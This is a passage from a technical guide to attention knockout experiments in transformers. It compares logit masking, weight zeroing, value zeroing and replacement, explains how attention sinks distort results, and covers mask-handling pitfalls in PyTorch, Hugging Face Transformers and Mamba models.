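This equality holds only if the zero value applies to the chosen reading tokens alone. In each layer and head, all readers of a source token share its single value vector, so overwriting that vector blocks every one of them, like zeroing a whole column of the attention matrix instead of selected cells. Suppose a researcher zeroes the values of all image tokens to stop the last position from reading the image. The question tokens then can't read the image either, and the image tokens can't read one another or themselves. Within one layer this makes no difference to the last position, because the model computes each row separately. But in the next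 layer, the last position reads question tokens that have lost image information too. This side effect doesn't matter for a score that compares outputs within one layer, but it can distort a knockout result based on the model's answer. A researcher who wants to block only particular readers can zero the weights instead.

Geva and colleagues remark that value zeroing effectively has the same blocking effect as their knockout. For a single reading token, this is right about the content, since neither method lets through anything from the source's value vector. But the output is 0.4 under value zeroing and 0.571 under logit masking. Within one head, the two outputs point in the same direction, but the one under logit masking is longer by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, which is 1.43 when the blocked tokens held 30% of the attention and 10 when they held 90%. Length matters because the model adds the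 output to the residual stream, where a longer vector has more effect relative to what is already there. The remark is therefore a good approximation when the source tokens receive little attention, but a poor one when they receive most of it.

### Adding up the heads

Each head in a layer has its own $m$, $v_B$ and $v_K$. Before adding up the heads' outputs, the model multiplies each one by a matrix, the output projection, which converts it to the length of the residual stream. Some papers write this as joining the head outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix $W_O$. The two descriptions agree, because $W_O$ divides into one block of rows $W_O^h$ for each head $h$. Multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, so the changes in the separate heads add up as well:

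$$\text{logit masking:}\quad \sum_h m_h\,(v_K^h - v_B^h)\,W_O^h \qquad\qquad \text{weight zeroing:}\quad -\sum_h m_h\,v_B^h\,W_O^h$$

With several heads, the outputs of the two schemes can differ in direction as well as length. Suppose one head gives 30% of its attention to the image and another gives 80%, that $v_K$ is 1 in both, and that the heads write to separate entries of the residual stream. Logit masking leaves an output of (1, 1), while weight zeroing leaves (0.7, 0.2). The changes in different heads can also cancel each other, so a small total change doesn't mean each head changed little.

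Wahba and colleagues use the arithmetic of a single head to estimate the effect of a knockout without running it. They wanted to know how much a word's score would drop if one head could no longer read certain image tokens, and a model such as LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads to test for every word. For each token they compute a gradient $G_j$, the rate at which the word's score rises with the attention weight on that token. With $\bar{G}$ as the weighted mean of these gradients over all tokens, the estimated drop is

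$$\frac{\sum_{j \in B} a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1-m}$$

Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for the attention that moves to other tokens, and dividing by $1-m$ accounts for the growth of the kept weights. The estimate would be exact if the score were a linear function of the head's output. In practice it was very close, and its rank correlation with the drops from real knockouts was at least 0.999 for the median word in each of six models. The estimated and real drops are both measured on the word's score immediately after the head's layer, so they exclude the effects of later layers.

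Later layers can reverse the comparison between the schemes. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, the robot model that also appears in *VLA-Trace*, and calculated how its action tokens would change if they could not read the start token. They added up the heads as above and included a further factor by which this model scales the result. The average change had a size of 5.67 under logit masking and 2.96 under value zeroing. The start token receives much attention but has a small value, so removing the value takes away little, while redistributing its attention enlarges everything else. The calculation left out queries for which some head gave the start token nearly all its attention, because dividing by $1-m$ becomes unstable as $m$ approaches one. Yet when they ran the model with each cut, logit masking changed the robot's planned actions less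 than value zeroing did in all 15 starting situations.

The two measurements are compatible because the formulas describe one layer at a time, taking its queries, keys and values as given. A cut changes the states passed to the next layer, which computes its own queries, keys and values from them. When a researcher cuts edges in several layers, $m$, $v_B$ and $v_K$ therefore differ from their values in the intact run in each layer after the first. Value zeroing also changes the states that later layers receive, so it preserves the original attention weights only in the first layer where it is applied.

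## How each masking scheme can mislead

Because logit masking shifts the blocked tokens' attention to the kept tokens, it can hide a route the model uses, or produce an effect that has little to do with the blocked tokens. Weight zeroing and value zeroing avoid both problems, but they can remove something the model needs even though it carries no information about the input.

### How logit masking can hide a dependence

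Suppose a reading token splits its attention evenly between two image tokens that show the same dog, and gives almost none to an image token that shows the sky. The dog tokens each have a value of 1 and the sky token has a value of 0, so the head's output is 1. If the researcher masks one dog token, its share of the attention moves to the other and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when the researcher masks both dog tokens and the attention moves to the sky token.

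Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use these weights and values in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* to illustrate what they call attention self-repair. In the notation of the previous section, masking one dog token changes the output by $m\,(v_K - v_B)$, which is zero because both means are 1. They compare this to a firing squad in which either of two shots would be fatal. Stopping only one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so each soldier looks innocent. Weight zeroing would reveal the dependence, because the output would fall to 0.5 without one dog token and to 0 without both.

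Gradients have the same blind spot. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, and $G_j$ the rate at which the score of the model's answer rises with that weight. Edin and colleagues show that the score rises with the token's logit at the rate

$$a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(G_j - G_k)$$

Each term contains the difference between two tokens' rates. If all the tokens with noticeable weight contribute equally, the sum is close to zero, however large their contributions are, because raising one token's logit takes weight from tokens that would have had the same effect. The sum equals $G_j - \bar{G}$, the term in the estimate by Wahba and colleagues, so an accurate approximation of a knockout will miss whatever the knockout misses.

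Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took the 1% of attention weights that contributed most to the output, and kept the cases in which at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal rates $G$. Every input contained such cases, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Masking the two largest logits together consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The counts show that self-repair is widespread, but they don't measure what share of a model's attention it affects, because Edin and colleagues chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of examples.

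Blocking the whole image at once prevents errors caused by duplicate information within the image, but not by duplicates in other groups. If the word "dog" in the question already contains information about the dog, the last position may read that information from both the word and the image. Masking the image then shifts attention to the word, and the answer stays the same. This correctly shows that the model doesn't need the direct route from the image, but it may still have used that route in the intact run. To detect such overlap, the researcher can block both groups in one run and compare the effect with the effects of blocking each separately. However, blocking both raises $m$, which can cause a different error.

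### How logit masking can create an effect

With both dog tokens masked, the sky token receives all the attention. If its value were −5 instead of 0, the output would fall to −5. The size of the effect would then depend mostly on a token that received almost no attention before masking.

Logit masking multiplies the kept weights by $1/(1-m)$, which reaches 100 when the blocked tokens held 99% of the attention. Suppose the image tokens hold 0.98 of the attention and have a mean value of 1, while two question tokens have weights of 0.015 and 0.005 and values of 2 and −8. The output is 0.97. Masking the image multiplies the other two weights by 50, to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes −0.5. Of this 1.47 drop, 0.98 comes from removing the image's contribution, and the other 0.49 comes from amplifying the question tokens' combined contribution from −0.01 to −0.5. Training probably does little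 to make the proportions between such small weights meaningful, because these weights hardly affect the intact model's output.

Values of $m$ this close to one do occur. In their calculation for the robot model π0.5, Zheng and colleagues left out the queries for which some head gave the start token more than 0.9999 of its attention. These were about 3% of queries overall, but around half of those in one layer. A knockout run on the model includes them and multiplies their kept weights by more than 10,000.

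### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. A head often gives most of its attention to such a token. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker that opens every text. The survey reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token is often the most attended one in 98% of heads.

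The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one. A head that attends to a verb's subject has to distribute its full attention even if the text contains no subject yet. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes this as an inability to abstain. Models learn to send unused attention to a fixed token with a small value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

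Wang tested the idea by training models of 10 to 350 million parameters with a phantom key added to every softmax. This key belongs to no token and has a value of zero. Adding it improved the models' predictions at every size, although the gain in the largest models was uncertain. Attention sinks disappeared when the query controlled how much attention a head could withhold from the tokens, but not when the model scaled each value by a function of that value alone. This supports the view that sinks exist to absorb unused attention.

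A sink's effect on a knockout depends on whether the researcher masks the sink too. Suppose the sink is the start token, with a weight of 0.9 and a value near zero, while the image tokens have a total weight of 0.08 and a text token has 0.02. If the researcher masks only the image tokens, the start token's weight rises to 0.978 and the text token's only to 0.022. Most of the freed attention goes to a token that adds almost nothing, so the result is close to what weight zeroing would give. Leaving the sink unmasked also weakens self-repair. If two dog tokens had weights of 0.05 each, masking one would raise the other only to 0.053.

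If the researcher instead masks the start token, the attention weight on the image rises to 0.8 and the weight on the text token to 0.2. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a full-strength mixture of image and text. The output may change a great deal, even though the blocked token held no information. This can happen by accident when the tested group is at the start of the prompt. Such amplification may partly explain why Geva and colleagues measured smaller drops when they left the first position unmasked, although in many statements that position was also part of the subject.

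OpenAI's gpt-oss has a phantom key in each head. This is useful here because a mask on the input tokens leaves the key in place, so it still absorbs freed attention as a kept start token does.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *See What You Are Told* that moving attention can break a model even when no edges are cut and every token is still readable. In the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, they took 60% of the attention that text tokens gave to sinks and distributed it among the other image tokens. When they did this in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. When they did it only in heads that already concentrated on relevant parts of the image, scores rose slightly, for example from 31.1 to 33.7 on the MM-Vet test. Logit masking may not do the same damage, because it sends freed attention to all kept tokens, not only to the image.

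### Sinks among the image tokens

Some image tokens are also sinks. Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA gives high attention to certain background patches whatever the question. Their state vectors have extremely large entries at the same positions as the start token's. Blocking attention from the text to these tokens hardly affected performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it considerably. A researcher who blocked only the image tokens that receive the most attention could therefore conclude that the model doesn't use the image.

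Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured such tokens in ten vision-language models. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention and lay outside the object the question was about. In seven of the models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

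They then changed the keys of these tokens so that the tokens no longer acted as attention sinks. In the four affected models whose layers can all read the whole prompt, the attention returned mainly to the text sink, usually the first token. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The image sinks had held 29 to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the size of the attention output. The attention a knockout takes from the image can therefore greatly overstate the content it removes.

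Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, each token can attend to only a limited stretch of the preceding text, and the text sink is too far back for the question tokens to reach. A few image tokens serve as sinks instead, and their values are of ordinary size. The same change to the keys altered Gemma-4's predictions far more, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero if two sets of predictions are identical) reaching 0.53, compared with at most 0.004 in the other four models.

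If a researcher masks the whole image in those layers of Gemma-4, the mask removes both the picture and its sinks, and the remaining text tokens receive all the attention. A drop in performance could then come from the missing picture, the missing sinks or the amplified text. Repeating the experiment with a smaller image could help separate these causes. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted within reach, a third to half of the question's attention in these layers returned to the text.

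Removing a sink can also change what a kept token does. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, studied image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, and typically found two or three sinks per image. When they masked the strongest sink over several layers of the encoder CLIP and reran those layers, another token became a sink in its place. Masking that token produced another, and the new sinks appeared in a roughly fixed order. Language models may behave differently, but the finding suggests that a mask over several layers can turn an ordinary kept token into a sink, which would alter the route the researcher wanted to test.

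### What zeroing takes away

Weight zeroing and value zeroing don't change the remaining attention weights, so they cause neither self-repair nor amplification within the attention step. However, they shrink the head's output as more attention is blocked. If 80% of the attention is blocked, the output is a fifth of a normal weighted average, which may be unlike the inputs later layers received in training.

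A small output isn't unusual in itself, because a head that attends to a sink also adds very little. The greater risk is that the outputs of many heads shrink at once, or that a component that is the same for every input disappears. If later layers depend on that component, the researcher would see a large effect and might wrongly conclude that the blocked tokens had supplied information specific to that input.

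Zeroing can also hide part of an effect. Transformers rescale a token's state before later components use it, so when attention adds less, the rest of the state becomes relatively larger. Edin and colleagues count this rescaling as another form of self-repair.

### The start token of π0.5

π0.5, the robot model examined by Zheng and colleagues, shows how far these schemes can diverge. It plans 50 steps of movement at a time, carries out the first five and then plans again. Its start token looks like an attention sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, this token received more attention than either all the image tokens combined or all the language tokens combined. In one layer it received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

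Zheng and colleagues compared three interventions on this token: removing its value, masking its logit, and replacing its value with one from another observation. For 15 starting situations, they calculated the root-mean-square difference between the planned actions and those from an unmodified run with the same observation and random noise. They also had the robot attempt household tasks, such as closing a fridge, in 250 simulated episodes per condition.

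| Change to the start token | Median change in planned actions | Mean change in planned actions | Successes in 250 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 107 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 0.238 | 140 |
| Logit masking | 0.036 | 0.051 | 116 |
| Value from another observation | 0.003 | 0.006 | 107 |

For comparison, in a separate sample of situations, unmodified plans for the same observation differed by about 0.33 when only the random noise changed. Value zeroing therefore had a substantial effect, and a researcher who used only that scheme would conclude that the actions depend on the start token. They do, but the token's value acts as a constant that the model needs. Anything the token might contain about the scene hardly affects the actions, since a value from a different scene worked almost as well.

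Replacing the start token's value could have had an effect in π0.5 because that token can attend to the images and the instruction, so its value could have differed between observations. In a causal language model, the first token attends only to itself, so its value is the same for every prompt that begins with that token. Swapping it between such prompts can never have an effect.

The comparison also shows that the immediate size of a change does not predict its final effect. Logit masking immediately changed the attention output nearly twice as much as value zeroing did, but it changed the planned actions far less. Zheng and colleagues considered whether the amplified tokens reproduce what the start token had contributed. If they did so exactly, masking would not change the attention output at all. Whatever makes masking less harmful must therefore involve the later layers or the later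 rounds of the calculation that refines the plan. The measurements do not identify the mechanism, and they leave out many queries in the layer where the start token receives the most attention.

Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the values of the first and last of the 50 action tokens with values from other observations, called donors. With two of the three donors, this moved the five executed actions by 0.016 and 0.017 and reduced success by 7.2 and 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the values of two early action tokens moved the executed actions less, by 0.006, but reduced success far more, by 28.4 points.

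A further complication is that value zeroing raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 19.4). In a second run the gain was 6.0 points (0.2 to 11.8), and halving the value instead of removing it gave 5.6. The gain from logit masking, 3.6 points, could be due to chance. The reason for the improvement is unknown. In the second run, successful episodes finished sooner without the value, after 393 steps instead of 443, and the planned actions grew or shrank with the scale of the value. The constant may therefore affect how strongly the robot moves, and this version of the model may make the robot move too cautiously for some of the tasks.

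### Replacing content instead of removing it

Replacement keeps the attention weights and swaps one value for another. In the dog example, replacing the value of one dog token with −1, taken from a photograph of a cat, lowers the output from 1 to 0. This reveals a dependence that logit masking would have hidden. If the value is constant, like that of π0.5's start token, the replacement matches the original and the output stays the same. Weight zeroing changes the output in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

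The result of replacing values depends on the donor, the source of the replacement values. In π0.5, replacing the values of the first and last action tokens moved the executed actions by 0.0027 with one donor, but by about six times as much with the other two. A donor that shares the relevant content with the original will show no effect, so it is safer to use several donors that differ from the original in whatever is being tested.

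Replacement can also lower performance by supplying wrong information. Masking or zeroing those two action tokens did not reduce the robot's success, but every replacement did, by 3 to 7 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that misleading content was worse than none. If so, the drops show that the tokens affect the robot's behavior, but not that they are necessary for the task.

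A less specific replacement is the blocked tokens' average contribution over many inputs, which preserves anything common to all inputs. In the earlier example with 10 added to every value, the original output was 11.3 and the image tokens had a mean value of 13. If the average over many images were 12, replacement would change the output by 0.3 × (12 − 13), or −0.3. Weight zeroing changed it by −3.9, mostly because it also removed the shared 10.

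The mean may not be the least harmful constant. The researcher can search for the constant that damages the model's predictions least when used for every input. If the damage grew with the square of the change in a single head's output, the best constant would be the average of $v_B$ over inputs, weighted by $m^2$. In a real model, later layers make the relationship more complicated, so the researcher has to run the model repeatedly to find the best constant. Any damage that remains cannot come from a poor choice of constant.

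Both methods test whether differences between inputs matter, so they can miss a feature that all the inputs share. For example, if every photograph contains a dog, the average does too. The opposite error occurs when the average comes from unsuitable inputs. Zheng and colleagues observed this when they replaced the attention weights, rather than the values, between π0.5's action tokens with an average pattern that depended only on the distance between tokens. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 64 of 150 episodes with patterns estimated on other tasks, compared with 58 for the unmodified model and 6 with equal weights. But on two further tasks, an average from the first three lowered the successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21, out of 50 episodes each.

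### Leaving only two tokens readable

Another option is to keep the sink and block almost everything else. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, did this with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", to which models often give answers like "frog". They used logit masking so that, in the chosen layers, the last token of the prompt could read only itself and the first token. They kept these two tokens because idle heads tend to attend to the first token, so the restriction should imitate an idle head.

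In the six models they measured, the last token already gave 64 to 80% of its attention to these two tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. A head with these proportions would have its kept weights multiplied by only 1.3 to 1.6. But the heads that matter most may be far from this average. A head that gives the two tokens only 5% of its attention would have their weights multiplied by 20.

In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the restriction around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, but applying it around layer 17 increased accuracy. Zhou and colleagues kept the attention weights in all other layers at their original values, so later heads could not respond by reading different tokens. When they applied the restriction from one layer through the last, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% at the best starting layer. The 67.8% is probably somewhat too high, because they chose that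 layer by its accuracy on the same prompts. But accuracy improved in all six models, which suggests that late attention promotes answers associated with the word "amphibian" and overrides what the models have already computed about "not".

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the attention output on negated prompts with the output from matching positive ones, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". If the model then answers "frog", the replacement may have removed the negation or added information from the positive prompt that favours "frog". Restricting attention to two tokens avoids this ambiguity because it brings in nothing from another prompt. However, it tests only whether the position needs information from any other tokens in those layers. A narrower knockout is needed to identify which tokens supplied that information.

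### Choosing a scheme

No scheme avoids both kinds of error, but their weaknesses differ, so a result that holds under two of them is more reliable. If weight zeroing has an effect but logit masking does not, the kept tokens may duplicate the blocked content, or the blocked tokens may supply a constant, and replacement can help distinguish these two cases. If only logit masking has an effect, amplification is a likely cause, and the researcher should check how much attention the blocked tokens held in each head.

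| Scheme | Question answered | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit masking | Can the reading token manage without these tokens if its attention goes elsewhere? | The kept tokens are greatly amplified, often because the block includes a sink | Kept tokens hold the same content | Record $m$ for each head, keep the sink readable, and block overlapping groups together |
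| Weight zeroing | Does the output change if this contribution disappears and nothing takes its place? | The model loses a constant or receives an unusually small output | Later rescaling makes up for part of the loss | Compare with mean replacement |
| Value zeroing | Does the output change if no token can read this content? | As for weight zeroing, or the loss affects readers outside the test | As for weight zeroing | Zero the weights of the chosen readers only |
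| Values from another input | Does the output depend on this input's content? | The donor supplies misleading content | The donor shares the relevant content | Use several donors that differ in the relevant respect |
| Mean or optimised constant | Do differences between inputs matter? | The constant comes from unsuitable inputs | All the inputs share the relevant feature | Use comparable inputs that vary in that feature |
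| Only the first and current token readable | Does this position need to read anything else in these layers? | Amplification in heads that seldom read these two tokens | The information arrived in other layers | Record the attention on the two tokens in each head, and vary the layers |

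## Making the mask take effect in a real model

A knockout can fail without any error message. If the mask never reaches the attention computation, the model gives its usual answer, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't need the route the mask was meant to block. This mistake is easy to make because current libraries contain several implementations of attention, which take masks in different forms and sometimes discard them.

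### The two schemes in code

The pseudocode below covers one head in one layer. `may_read` is the model's normal mask, which is True in every cell the causal mask allows, and `cut` marks the edges to remove.

```
cut = n × n matrix filled with False
for r in reading_tokens:
    for c in source_tokens:
        cut[r, c] = True

attend(Q, K, V, may_read, cut, scheme):
    if scheme is "logit masking":
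        may_read = may_read AND (NOT cut)
    logits = Q Kᵀ / sqrt(d_k)
    logits = −infinity wherever may_read is False
    weights = softmax of each row of logits
    if scheme is "weight zeroing":
        weights = 0 wherever cut is True
    return weights × V
```

The researcher passes in `cut` for the chosen layers and heads, and a matrix filled with False for all the others. Combining the two matrices with AND can block cells but never unblock them, so future tokens stay hidden.

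The double loop marks all four edges between the groups. The shorter `cut[[2, 3], [0, 1]] = True` would leave two of them open, because the Python libraries NumPy and PyTorch pair up the two lists and mark only the cells (2, 0) and (3, 1).

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) implemented logit masking in two models that process video, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They modified the models' attention function to take a list of cuts. Each cut specifies a reading token and a run of source tokens, and the function sets the logits between them to minus infinity.

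Ready-made code also needs checking. In candle_mi, a library for such experiments, *intervention.rs* adds minus infinity before the softmax, but the function that builds the mask skips any edge whose position lies beyond the end of the input. A wrong token index can therefore leave the connection uncut without raising an error, unless the researcher also calls a separate validation function.

The library can also change weights after the softmax, but it then renormalises the row, so multiplying an edge by zero has the same effect as masking its logit rather than zeroing its weight. Another option sets an edge to a fixed value and spreads the difference evenly over all other columns, including those of future tokens. In the earlier example, a text token gave 0.3 of its attention to the image, 0.5 to the start token and 0.2 to itself. If one more token followed, setting the image edges to zero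 this way would give weights of 0.6 for the start token, 0.3 for the text token and 0.1 for the future token.

### What each implementation accepts

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, offers a choice of attention implementations, or backends. They perform the same computation, but Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists different mask formats for them:

| Backend | Mask format |
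|---|---|
| `eager` | a number for each cell, which the code adds to the logit |
| `sdpa` | True or False for each cell, or numbers as for `eager` |
| `flash_attention_2` | one entry per token, to mark padding |
| `flex_attention` | a special object called a BlockMask |

`flash_attention_2` is unsuitable for most knockouts because its mask has one entry per token, which can hide a token from every query but can't stop a single query from attending to it. According to PyTorch's *nn.attention.flex attention*, FlexAttention takes a function that changes each logit depending on its head, query and key, which is enough for logit masking.

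Hugging Face describes it as a common mistake to use the padding-mask convention in a numerical mask that the code adds to the logits. In a padding mask, 1 means "keep" and 0 means "hide", but in an added mask, 0 means "keep" and 1 only raises the logit slightly. The mistake therefore blocks nothing but still changes the output. In the earlier example, the exponentiated logits were 5, 2, 1 and 2, with the two image tokens in the middle. Adding 1 to the logits of the other two tokens multiplies their exponentials by 2.72, so the image's share of attention falls from 30% to 14%, which looks like a weak knockout effect. The same mistake in the causal part of the mask also lets tokens attend to future tokens.

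Using True and False in the mask is no safer, because their meanings vary between functions. PyTorch's reference page for the function behind `sdpa`, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, warns that True means "may read" there but "hide" in PyTorch's older MultiheadAttention module. Even library developers have confused the two. Hugging Face's software change *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* corrected code that had converted a numerical mask to True and False the wrong way round. Zero, which meant "may read", became False, and the large negative number that meant "hide" became True. With an inverted causal mask, each token can read only the tokens after it, and the last token can read nothing.

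### Masks that disappear

In the Transformers library, the natural way to cut edges in selected layers is to register a custom attention function that changes the mask and then calls the standard function. If the researcher doesn't also register a mask function under the same name, the library passes no mask, so even the causal mask is lost. A contributor who ran into this while changing a minor detail added a warning in *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, noting that the model "starts to cheat" because it can attend to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

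A missing mask can also be normal, because the library code in *masking utils* may return none when a simple causal flag is enough. PyTorch raises an error if it receives both the flag and a mask, so the custom function has to turn off the flag and supply a complete mask. If that mask blocks only the knockout cells, tokens can attend to later positions.

According to a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Causal masking hint*, one fast path in MultiheadAttention overrides a mask that the user supplies. The module can take this path only when the user doesn't request the attention weights. *BugZoo*, a collection of typical bugs compiled by the formal verification project TorchLean, cites a report that the module ignored its causal flag when the user did request the weights. Requesting the weights to inspect a knockout can therefore change which mask applies.

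### Fused kernels and returned weights

Most fast backends use fused kernels, which compute the logits, the softmax and the weighted average together without storing the full attention matrix. This leaves the researcher no weights to set to zero, so the weight zeroing in the pseudocode needs `eager`, which computes the weights explicitly.

The researcher can work around this by running the fused kernel twice, once normally and once with the source tokens' value vectors set to zero, and using the second output only for the reading tokens. For those tokens, the result is the same as with weight zeroing, apart from rounding.

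In Transformers, an attention function returns its output and, optionally, the weights. Using a hook (a function that runs after the layer and can change what it returns) to set some of these weights to zero has no effect on the answer, because the layer has already used the original weights to compute its output. The change has to come earlier, in the mask or inside the attention function.

Adding a mask can also change which kernel PyTorch automatically chooses, and according to its reference page, the output may differ between kernels. A reply in the forum thread *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?* lists two kernels for Nvidia GPUs that accept custom masks, and FlashAttention is not one of them. An intact run without a mask may therefore use a different kernel from the knockout run, which adds a rounding difference to the measured effect. A better baseline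 is a run with the same kind of mask but no cuts.

### Grouped heads, sliding windows and cached tokens

In many current models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. PyTorch's example has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves four query heads. Masking individual heads in this example requires 32 mask matrices, one for each query head rather than one for each key-value head. Value zeroing affects all four heads that share a value vector unless the code first copies the vector for each head.

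Most layers in Gemma-4 have a sliding window, which limits how far back they can read. The Transformers library uses a custom mask as it is and skips the functions that normally build one, so the researcher has to include both the causal rule and the window. A single mask without the window would let these layers read further back than usual, so the run would differ from the intact one by more than the knockout.

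During generation, the model usually processes one new token at a time, so the mask has one row and a column for every token so far. A token at position 40 in the full sequence is in row 0 of this mask, so code that indexes row 40 will miss it. PyTorch's causal flag can't replace the mask here because it aligns the causal pattern with the upper left corner, which would let a single new query attend only to the first token.

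### Rows with nothing left to read

If logit masking closes every cell in a row, the exponentials and their sum are all zero. Each weight is then zero divided by zero, which a computer records as NaN ("not a number"). Implementations usually subtract the row's largest logit before taking exponentials, and an Apple engineer explains in the forum thread *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)* that this step already produces NaN, because it subtracts minus infinity from itself.

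The error spreads in the next layer, where even tokens that aren't allowed to read the affected token can become NaN, since zero times NaN is still NaN. This is easy to notice in a single run, but an analysis script that skips missing values when it averages will silently drop those inputs.

PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax* explains that the `sdpa` function now gives an attention output of zero for a query that may read nothing, while the ordinary softmax function still returns NaN. The same knockout can therefore run normally under `sdpa` and fail under `eager`. Weight zeroing also gives zero when all the attention is on blocked tokens.

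Some code uses a large negative number instead of minus infinity. Modular's *mha_mask*, for example, defines a mask value of −10,000. In an ordinary row this works, because $e^{-10000}$ is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. In a fully blocked row it doesn't, because adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{x_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{x_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{x_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{x_k}} = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

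Suppose a token has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens it may normally read, including itself, and a logit of 3 for a future token. The causal mask closes the future cell and the knockout closes the other three, both with the same number. The results depend on the implementation:

| Treatment of the four logits | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| Minus infinity, ordinary softmax | NaN |
| Minus infinity, PyTorch's `sdpa` | none, the output is zero |
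| Add −10,000, 32-bit numbers | 0.24, 0.09, 0.03, 0.64 |
| Add −10,000, 16-bit numbers (fp16) | 0.25 each |
| Replace each logit with −10,000 | 0.25 each |

In the third row, the token reads everything the researcher tried to block and gives 64% of its attention to the future token. In the fourth row, rounding removes the differences between the logits, because fp16 numbers near 10,000 are 8 apart. Replacing the logits with a large negative number, as MaxText (a library for training language models) does, gives equal weights at any precision. The token can read the future token in all three cases, and nothing in the output indicates an error.

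A larger number doesn't solve the problem. The Apple engineer found that −1,000,000,000 became minus infinity when stored in fp16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, so the row still became NaN.

In a causal model, every token can normally read itself, so a row becomes empty only if the mask also closes that cell. This happens when a researcher hides the first token from every token, including itself. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) came close to this in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, where they hid all image tokens with a given label, such as "sky", from every image token, including the hidden ones. System tokens came before the image in their models, so every row kept some open cells. If the image had come first and its first token had been labelled "sky", that token would have had nothing to read.

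Padding can also cause empty rows. To process prompts of different lengths together, software often adds empty tokens at the start of the shorter ones. Under a causal mask, the first of these tokens can attend only to itself, and the padding mask blocks that. A user in the forum thread *Left padded transformer input with causal mask* got NaN for every padded sequence this way. Cross-attention layers, which some models use to read an image, can have empty rows too. If all their keys come from the image, blocking the whole image leaves no keys to attend to.

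The simplest way to avoid fully blocked rows is to leave each token's edge to itself open and either run one prompt at a time or put the padding at the end. If the experiment has to cut a token's edge to itself, the start token can stay readable. For cross-attention, the researcher can set the attention output to zero directly. In every case, the code should count the open cells in each row before the model runs. It should count them in the final mask, because some versions of Hugging Face's mask code reopen fully blocked rows to avoid NaN.

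### Models with other routes between tokens

Even a correct attention mask doesn't isolate two tokens if the model has another route for moving information between them. Mamba models have two such routes. In each layer, a convolution first mixes every token with the three before it. A recurrent step then passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a running state.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to cut single edges in Mamba-2.8b. Because the recurrent step is linear, they could calculate exactly how much one token contributed to another through it, and they subtracted that amount. The model could often still refer to the token they had tried to block, both when copying text and when recalling facts. The convolution had already passed some of that token's content to the next three tokens, and from there it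 reached later tokens through the same recurrent step. Subtracting this content as well is difficult because a nonlinear function after the convolution blends the tokens' contributions.

They therefore blocked the token for all later positions. At the chosen layers, they replaced its input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They tested this on 700 facts, in windows of ten layers. Blocking the non-subject tokens in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject lowered that probability in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. This resembles the pattern in transformers, but it doesn't show that the last position gets information directly from the subject, because the tokens in between also lost access to it.

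Endy and colleagues went back to cutting single edges, which they did by zeroing entries in the matrix form of the recurrent step. For Mamba-2 they had to rewrite the layer because the original code never computes this matrix. They consider this simple method adequate because it reproduced the main pattern known from transformers.

However, their method leaves the convolution in place. They list convolution among the operations that don't depend on other tokens, but in Mamba-2.8b it spans four tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", with one token per word, the convolution at "by" covers "Music", "is", "owned" and "by". Information from "Music" can therefore still reach "by", even within one layer, after the entry between them is set to zero. A drop in probability still shows that the cut entries mattered, but an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the information.

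Increases are also hard to interpret. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token of Mamba-1 from reading itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They traced the jump to the last layer but left the explanation to future work. The cut may create a state that did not occur in training.

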